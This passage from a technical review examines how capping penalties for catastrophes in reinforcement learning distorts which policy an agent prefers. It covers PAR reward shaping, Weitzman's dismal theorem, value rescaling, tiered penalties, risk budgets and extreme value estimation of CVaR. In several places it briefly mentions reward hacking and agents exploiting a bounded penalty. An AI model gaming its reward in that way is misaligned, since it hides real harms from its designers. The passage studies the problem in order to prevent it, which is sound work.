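| Logarithm of a sigmoid | Yes | No | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | Yes | Yes | 67.0% |
| PAR | Yes | Yes | 70.8% |

This is good evidence for a ceiling but not for a floor. The direct test used a reward with a ceiling and no floor, which did much better than the raw score, although the model's win rate still fell during training. PAR, which also has a floor, did better still, but the two methods use different reference scores, so the floor may not explain the gap. Clipping on both sides failed completely, perhaps because its limits rise with the average score and so never stop training from pushing scores higher.

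Fu and colleagues describe low rewards as relatively safe to optimize and high rewards as more vulnerable to hacking, but PAR also flattens differences among low rewards. We calculate that a response 5 points below the reference gets a reward of 0.0067 and one 10 points below gets 0.00005. The first 5-point drop below the reference therefore lowers the reward by 0.49, and the next lowers it by less than 0.007.

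Their second argument supports limiting both positive and negative rewards. Large rewards of either sign increase the variance of returns, which makes returns harder for the critic to predict. Consistent with this, PAR had a smaller effect under GRPO, which has no critic. But the experiments covered ordinary dialogue and didn't test how a floor affects responses that do serious harm. Under the definition given earlier, which counts any disaster with too small a penalty as reward hacking, a floor can cause reward hacking as well as prevent it.

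### When a remote disaster dominates every choice

Unbounded losses raise a problem of their own. Economists who study climate change have debated it in terms of utility, the negative of a cost. A common choice is

utility = c^(1−η)/(1 − η)

where c is consumption, meaning what people have to live on, with today's level set to 1. A larger η means more aversion to risk.

Suppose there is a 1-in-100,000 chance that consumption falls to a millionth of today's level. With η = 2, utility is −1/c, so the disaster has a utility of −1 million and contributes −10 to the average, while the ordinary outcome contributes about −1. By our calculation, this risk is as bad as a certain 91% cut in consumption. With η = 0.5, utility can't fall below zero, and the same risk is as bad as a certain cut of only 0.002%.

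Under expected utility with a plausible level of risk aversion, a catastrophe can dominate a decision even if its probability is negligible. Buchholz and Schymura (2012) call this the tyranny of catastrophic risk in *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*. With low risk aversion, the catastrophe stops mattering as its probability approaches zero. They consider both results ethically unacceptable. In a 2010 version of the paper, they also say that most alternatives to expected utility aim to give catastrophes more attention and might make the tyranny worse. For instance, CVaR at 5% can multiply the weight of a remote disaster by 20.

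Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows how limited evidence can produce this problem. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve of unknown width. Any finite amount of data leaves some probability that the width is much larger than estimated. Averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution whose tail shrinks only as a power law.

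The value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls. As with entropic risk, this growth is faster than the decline in probability. The expected value of an extra guaranteed unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, a result Weitzman calls the dismal theorem.

A minimum level of consumption makes the answer finite. Weitzman derives this minimum from λ, the rate at which people would trade consumption for a lower risk of death. With η = 2, the minimum is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. Estimates for individual lives suggest a λ of about 100, which gives a minimum of about 1%. For the end of civilization, λ might be 1,000 or more, which would lower the minimum to 0.1% or less.

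The choice has a large effect. With η = 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c² times its value today. We calculate that a 1-in-10,000 chance of ending up at the minimum adds about 1 to the expected value of a future unit when λ is 100, and about 100 when λ is 1,000. Weitzman concludes that a bound makes the result finite, but that the result then depends on a limit nobody knows how to set.

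### Replies to the dismal theorem

Nordhaus replies in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. In another paper, he explains that the expected loss is infinite only if the tail is heavy and exposure is unlimited. Weitzman answers in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that standard climate models also depend on an arbitrary choice. They extend a formula for the damage from mild warming to extreme warming, where other formulas that fit mild warming equally well give very different results.

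Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews some critics' argument that if an extra unit of future consumption has infinite value, society should save something for the future, but not necessarily everything. Millner points out that this assumes society can pass on consumption with certainty. If it can't, the infinite value can return. In one example, the probability of extreme temperatures falls with the square of the temperature and damage rises with the square. If no policy can thin that tail, welfare is finite only when η is below 1.5.

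Millner accepts the criticism that Weitzman used the wrong kind of utility function. Other functions keep welfare finite, and some make policy fairly insensitive to the tail. *Expected utility and catastrophic consumption risk* (2016) gives the exact conditions a utility function must meet. But choosing such a function still requires a judgment about how bad a catastrophe is for society. Bounding each person's utility may not be enough either, because Millner shows that social welfare can still be unbounded if a tiny share of people are extremely averse to risk.

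*An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000) raises the opposite concern, that expected utility can be insensitive to events with small probabilities. For example, as we saw, if the bound is 10, an agent that minimizes the mean accepts up to a 10% chance of any disaster for a benefit of 1. Even with a bound of a million, it would accept up to a one-in-a-million chance for the same benefit, however bad the disaster.

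Weitzman allows an exception to the dismal theorem when people have good reason to believe that total damage is limited. This is usually true of a warehouse robot, which can't destroy much more than the warehouse and the people in it. A bound at that level keeps speculative losses from dominating the calculation without understating any real ones. The argument supports a bound near the largest credible loss, but not a bound of 10 when a fire does 1,000 of damage.

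### When compression does no harm

We find four cases in which a designer can use a single penalty, or clip losses, without changing which policy is best:

- **Every catastrophe is avoidable.** The agent starts in a safe state and learns the best policy, and both the penalty and the true losses exceed the threshold of Thomas and colleagues.
- **All catastrophes are equally bad.** The penalty K then equals their common true loss, and there is no difference in severity to lose.
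- **The agent affects how often catastrophes happen but not how severe they are.** Suppose that under every policy, nine in ten catastrophes cause a loss of 1,000 and the tenth causes 10,000. A fixed penalty of 1,900, the average, gives the correct mean. It also gives the correct CVaR if catastrophes are less common than α and always cost more than other outcomes. For entropic risk, the correct penalty is the entropic risk of the severity itself, which is about 7,700 at β = 0.001.
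- **Clipping removes too little to change the ranking.** Two policies keep their order under CVaR if clipping removes less than the gap between their true CVaRs. Policies A and B fail the test narrowly, because clipping removes 396 from B's CVaR and the gap is 392.

The third case can stop applying when the agent gains new options. If the drone can fly only over the river, a fixed penalty equal to the average loss in a crash there is enough. Once it can also fly over the motorway, its route affects how severe a crash would be, and the same penalty leads it to fly over the traffic.

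## Ways to keep severity in the reward

To keep the drone away from the traffic, a designer has to make its training reflect the difference in severity between the two crashes. Using the true losses would do that, but very large penalties can make training unstable, which is one reason designers bound them. The methods below try to keep the difference without the instability, or to enforce it outside the reward.

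### Rescaling inside the value update

Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, wanted Atari agents to learn from raw scores. They point out that clipping makes knocking down one pin in Bowling worth as much as knocking down all ten. Their method shrinks large numbers with the function

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz, with ε = 0.01

The function h turns a loss of 10 into 2.4 and a loss of 1,000 into 40.6. It never levels off, and it has an exact inverse, h⁻¹, so a program can recover the original loss.

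The program learns to predict the return from each state. After every step, it moves its prediction towards a target, which is normally r + γv′, where r is the reward and v′ is the prediction for the next state. Pohlen and colleagues use this target instead:

h(r + γh⁻¹(v′))

The network outputs shrunken predictions. Each update restores the next state's prediction, v′, to its original scale, adds the reward, and shrinks the total again. Van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, distinguish this from shrinking each reward separately, which gives a target of h(r) + γv′.

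The two warehouse robots from earlier show why the difference matters. One starts a fire that does 1,000 of damage in a single step, and the other does 10 of damage in each of 100 steps. Ignoring discounting and deliveries, we calculate these penalties:

| | Fire | Scraping |
|---|---|---|
| True loss | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rescaling each reward | 40.6 | 241.7 |
| Rescaling inside the update | 40.6 | 40.6 |

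The scraping and the fire have equal total penalties, but rescaling each reward makes the scraping look six times as bad. Rescaling inside the update keeps them equal because it shrinks only the total.

This is exact only if chance plays no part or the rescaling is linear, as it is in Pop-Art. Otherwise the network learns the average of the shrunken returns, in which rare disasters count for too little. Policy B's 2% chance of losing 1,000 becomes an average loss of 0.02 × 40.6 = 0.81, while policy C's certain loss of 5 becomes 1.50. The agent prefers B to C, although B's mean true loss is four times as high. It still ranks A, at 0.10, ahead of B, which an agent with clipped losses would not.

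Van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues give a similar example with gains and a related function. Their agent can prefer a certain value of 1 to a gamble that yields 2/p with small probability p, although the gamble is worth twice as much on average. The function treats losses as the mirror image of gains, so the same agent would accept a small chance of a huge loss to avoid a modest but certain one.

Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge that randomness in the environment can change the solution. Their proof that the updates converge in random environments covers only small discount factors. Using their constants, we calculate that it covers values below about 0.02, but they trained with 0.999.

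The method worked well in practice on Atari games, which involve little chance. The best agent in the experiments beat an average human player on 40 of 42 games, although it also learned from human demonstrations. It did significantly worse with the ordinary update in a test on six games. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (de la Cruz, Du and Taylor, 2018) also reports better results after adding the function to another learning method. The paper's printed formula applies h to each step's term instead of the total, which would count the future value up to 20 times, but this is probably a misprint.

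### Penalties in widely spaced tiers

A designer who can rank harms but not measure them can space the penalties so widely that avoiding a greater harm always takes priority over avoiding a lesser one. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) does this for robots that must reach a goal while avoiding certain regions. Each penalty tier is C times the one below it.

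C must be at least the length of the longest trip the robot could need between any two regions, if it always takes the shortest of the routes that enter the fewest unwanted regions. The penalty for one step in a higher tier is then at least as large as the penalty for an entire detour in the tier below. With C = 50, the penalty might be 0.1 for an ordinary step, 5 for a step in an unwanted region, 250 for a step in a strictly forbidden region, and 12,500 for ending the episode in the worst possible place.

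The tier for forbidden regions makes the robot take a longer route around the region that matters most. If that tier is removed, the robot treats all unwanted regions alike and enters as few as possible, even if one of those it enters is the region that matters most. Leahy and colleagues demonstrated this in two grid worlds. Their physics simulation left out the forbidden tier because their method for continuous movements doesn't support it.

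In one robot experiment, the penalties made it harder for training to converge, so the researchers introduced them only after the robot could reach its goals. Numerical precision also limits the number of tiers. Neural networks usually train with 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. If each tier is C = 50 times the one below it, a penalty five tiers above the step cost is about 312 million times as large, so adding the two would erase the step cost.

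Their proofs also assume no randomness. With C = 50, a 1% chance of a forbidden step carries an average penalty of 2.5, which is less than the penalty for one certain step in an unwanted region. For the ranking to hold when probabilities differ by as little as 0.1%, we calculate that the tiers must differ by a factor of 50/0.001 = 50,000. This factor resembles the penalty of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, which is also an episode length divided by a difference in probability.

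Such wide spacing creates the opposite error to a single penalty. If a broken vase is one tier below an injury, the robot will break 49 vases to lower the chance of an injury by 0.1%. That may be right for a serious injury, but if bruises are in the same tier, the robot will do the same for a bruise.

### A probability budget for each class of severity

A designer can limit how often a severe harm happens instead of assigning it a penalty. For example, the designer might allow a 5% chance of a disaster with losses from 10 up to 100, and a 0.05% chance of one with losses from 100 up to 10,000.

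| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss from 10 up to 100 (limit 5%) | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance of a loss from 100 up to 10,000 (limit 0.05%) | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Within both limits? | Yes | No | Yes |

B exceeds its limit by a factor of 40, and its lower total chance of disaster doesn't help, because an unused allowance in one class can't offset an excess in the other. The designer can then choose between A and C by mean loss or by CVaR. Each limit needs only a yes/no signal, so this method keeps the simple labels and stable scale that make bounded penalties attractive. Roy and colleagues' constrained training method can handle several such limits at once.

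The limits also cap the expected harm from disasters, in this case at 0.05 × 100 + 0.0005 × 10,000 = 10. Each class contributes at most 5, because the second class has a limit 100 times stricter and a largest loss 100 times as high. This cap only holds if losses in the top class have a maximum.

Losses in the same class still count equally, however severe they are. A loss of 9,000 uses no more of the allowance than a loss of 100, so the agent may choose the worse disaster if it earns slightly more. The agent also has no reason to stay below a limit, so it will use the whole allowance if risk brings any reward.

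Strict limits on the chance of a severe disaster are slow to verify. We calculate that an agent has to complete about 6,000 episodes without one before the designer can be 95% confident that the chance per episode is below 0.05%. For a limit of one in a million, it would have to complete about 3 million episodes.

### Estimating the far tail

CVaR on the true losses would preserve severity without classes, but estimating it directly relies on the few episodes in the far tail. Davar and colleagues instead estimate that tail from moderately bad episodes by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the losses above a threshold. A theorem from extreme value theory justifies this for many distributions if the threshold is high enough. Their program estimates CVaR in three steps.

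1. Run a batch of episodes and choose a threshold u. The program tries 20 candidates, from the level that 21% of losses exceed to the level that 2% exceed, and uses goodness-of-fit tests to pick a low one above which the losses fit the distribution.
2. Fit the scale σ and the tail weight ξ to the excesses over u.
3. Extrapolate to the tail fraction α with the formula

CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ), where s = P(L > u)/α

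To improve the policy, the program changes each policy parameter slightly, re-estimates CVaR, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. If no threshold gives a good fit, the program estimates CVaR by averaging the worst episodes instead.

Clipping makes this estimate too low for Cai and Tan's Pareto losses, which have a mean of 1,000. Suppose the threshold is 2,309, which 10% of losses exceed. With enough data, the fit gives ξ = 1/3 and σ = 1,436, and the formula gives the correct CVaR at 1%, 11,925. If the designer clips losses at 5,000, 23% of the losses above the threshold become exactly 5,000. We calculate that the fit then gives ξ = −0.44, which implies that losses have a maximum, and a CVaR of about 5,590. The goodness-of-fit tests might reject this fit, but averaging the worst 1% of the clipped losses instead gives only 5,000. The method therefore needs unclipped losses,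 and so does its 2026 successor, which uses the same formulas.

Davar and colleagues first tested the method on losses with a known best policy. They minimized CVaR at 0.2% with batches of 2,000 episodes, so the ordinary estimate relied on only four episodes per batch. The extreme value method approached the best policy faster, and its advantage was larger when the losses had heavier tails.

They then applied it to a bank that has sold an option and must decide how much of one type of risk to offset. Their method again had smaller errors, especially with batches of 1,000, where the ordinary estimate of CVaR at 0.1% depends on a single episode. Neither method converged exactly to the best policy. Their method also changes one parameter at a time, which makes it too slow for large neural networks.

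Pérez Mendoza and Godin solve that problem by calculating the gradient for all parameters at once. They trained two identical networks to hedge an option on a share whose price occasionally jumps, one with the ordinary estimate of CVaR at 0.1% and one with the extreme value estimate. The table shows their hedging losses on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% with the largest option payoffs.

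| | Ordinary estimate | Extreme value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme paths, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths, maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The improvement on extreme paths is large, and it persisted when Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained with between 50,000 and 400,000 paths. But they caution that overall risk did not necessarily fall by the same amount. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the extreme value method lowered CVaR faster at first, but the two methods had similar CVaR after about 20 of the 50 passes through the data.

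Extrapolation works only if moderate and extreme losses follow the same pattern. Price jumps of different sizes may do so, but a warehouse robot's record of dented boxes contains no information about fires. The method adds nothing for policy B because every loss is either 0 or 1,000, with no moderate losses to extrapolate from.

### A second limit on true losses

The remedy Armstrong and Brigo propose for traders also works for agents. The designer trains the agent on a bounded cost but also limits a quantity that grows faster than the true loss, such as the average squared loss. A limit of 100 on the average squared loss would rule out policy B (20,000) and allow A (4) and C (25).

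This limit needs no classes because the chance of disaster it allows falls smoothly as severity rises. If nothing else goes wrong, it allows a 1% chance of losing 100, a 0.01% chance of losing 1,000 or a 0.0001% chance of losing 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the loss cuts the allowed chance a hundredfold, while a CVaR limit on the true losses would cut it only tenfold.

Squaring the losses makes the limit even harder to estimate than CVaR. Cai and Tan's Pareto losses have an average square of 4 million, but an estimate of that average has infinite variance however many episodes it uses, because a single huge loss can dominate the sample. A smaller power, such as 1.5, reduces this problem but also gives the largest losses less weight.

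*The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) studies the other remedy mentioned earlier for traders, a quantile or CVaR limit that applies throughout the trading period. For an agent, such a limit would still have to use true losses.

### Pricing harms in one currency

All these methods except the tiers need a measure of true loss, and even a budget needs a way to sort disasters into classes. Expressing rewards in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest, would provide such a measure. If a dented crate costs $50 and a warehouse fire costs $5 million, one fire counts as much as 100,000 dented crates. An insurer or a safety officer can dispute that ratio, but would find it difficult to dispute penalties of 3 and 10 points.

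Designers who put prices on outcomes still have to decide whose losses count, and how much. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those with a stake in how a car drives, and note that their interests may deserve different weights in different places. They found no research on measuring how well a reward reflects those interests.

Pricing outcomes in money also doesn't solve the original training problem. If the designer divides every price by a million to keep the numbers small, a fire costs 5 but a dented crate costs 0.00005, which may be too small to affect what the agent learns. The designer may still have to rescale or clip the reward for training, but can use the unclipped prices to judge the result.

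### When the severity estimates are wrong

Giving every disaster the same penalty still requires an estimate of severity, because it assumes that all disasters are equally bad. A single penalty therefore doesn't avoid the common objection that nobody can reliably estimate the severity of a disaster that has never happened, though a designer might consider it more honest than inventing a number for each disaster.

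For the drone, that estimate is wrong by a factor of 100. A crash costs $20,000 over the river and $2 million over the motorway, and the mean loss per flight is $60 on the river route and $2,000 on the motorway route. Suppose the river route costs more to fly, and the designer knows the crash probabilities and the cost of a river crash but misjudges the cost of a motorway crash by a factor of 10. The table shows how much more the drone's choice costs per flight, on average, than the best choice.

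| Extra cost of the river route | Best route | Motorway crash put at $200,000 | Motorway crash put at $20 million | Same penalty for every crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | River | $0 | $0 | $1,840 |
| $1,000 | River | $940 | $0 | $940 |
| $5,000 | Motorway | $0 | $3,060 | $0 |

With a single penalty of any size, the drone chooses the motorway in every row because it crashes less often there. The low estimate never does worse than a single penalty and sometimes does much better. The high estimate is best when safety is cheap, but makes the drone overspend when safety is expensive. In the worst case, when the river route costs just under $19,940 extra, the high estimate wastes about $18,000 per flight, whereas a single penalty can never lose more than $1,940.

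A severity estimate can be worse than none, but only if it is too high and avoiding the disaster means giving up a lot of other reward. When the two routes are otherwise equally good, the estimate has to be too low by a factor of more than 33 before the drone makes the same mistake as with a single penalty.

A fixed penalty also doesn't solve the separate problem of disasters that nobody has thought of, because it applies only to outcomes the designer has labelled as catastrophic.

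### Moving the bound and scoring true losses

A designer who keeps a bounded penalty can test whether the bound matters by changing it. The table shows CVaR at 5% for the three policies as the clipping limit rises.

| Clipping limit | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | B |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 5 | B |
| 20 | 8 | 8 | 5 | C |
| 40 | 8 | 16 | 5 | C |
| No limit | 8 | 400 | 5 | C |

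Doubling the limit from 10 to 20 changes the choice from B to C, which reveals the problem even though 20 is still far below B's true loss of 1,000. If the program has recorded the unclipped losses, the designer can recalculate the table without new training. Retraining at a few different limits is a stronger test because it can also produce policies that the agent would never have found with the original limit.

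The choice can stay the same over a wide range of limits and still be wrong. Suppose a fourth policy has a 0.01% chance of losing a million and otherwise loses nothing. Its clipped CVaR stays below C's until the limit reaches 2,500, so a designer who stopped raising the limit at 1,000 would see no change. The test should therefore cover limits up to the largest credible loss.

Li and colleagues recommend the same kind of check when estimating medical harm. Their estimate depends on how closely a patient's results under two treatments are related, which doctors can't observe because each patient receives only one. They advise trying a range of plausible values instead of fixing one. A designer can do the same with uncertain penalties for disasters, and spend the most effort on those where the policy changes within the plausible range.

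The designer can evaluate the agent on unclipped losses, whatever cost it trains on. Knox and colleagues advise defining the true reward separately from any additions that help the agent learn, and reporting the return under both. Designers can likewise report both clipped and unclipped losses. If the clipped CVaR falls during training while the unclipped CVaR rises, the agent is exploiting the bound.

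This requires the simulator to record how bad each disaster was, so it can't stop at the first collision. It also requires enough disasters to measure, and the fourth policy has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 test episodes without one. Pérez Mendoza and Godin's separate sample of extreme price paths is a useful model because they selected the paths by what happened in the market, not by how either network performed. A designer can likewise test an agent on brake failures or sudden gusts, as long as the final estimate weights each result by how often the hazard occurs.
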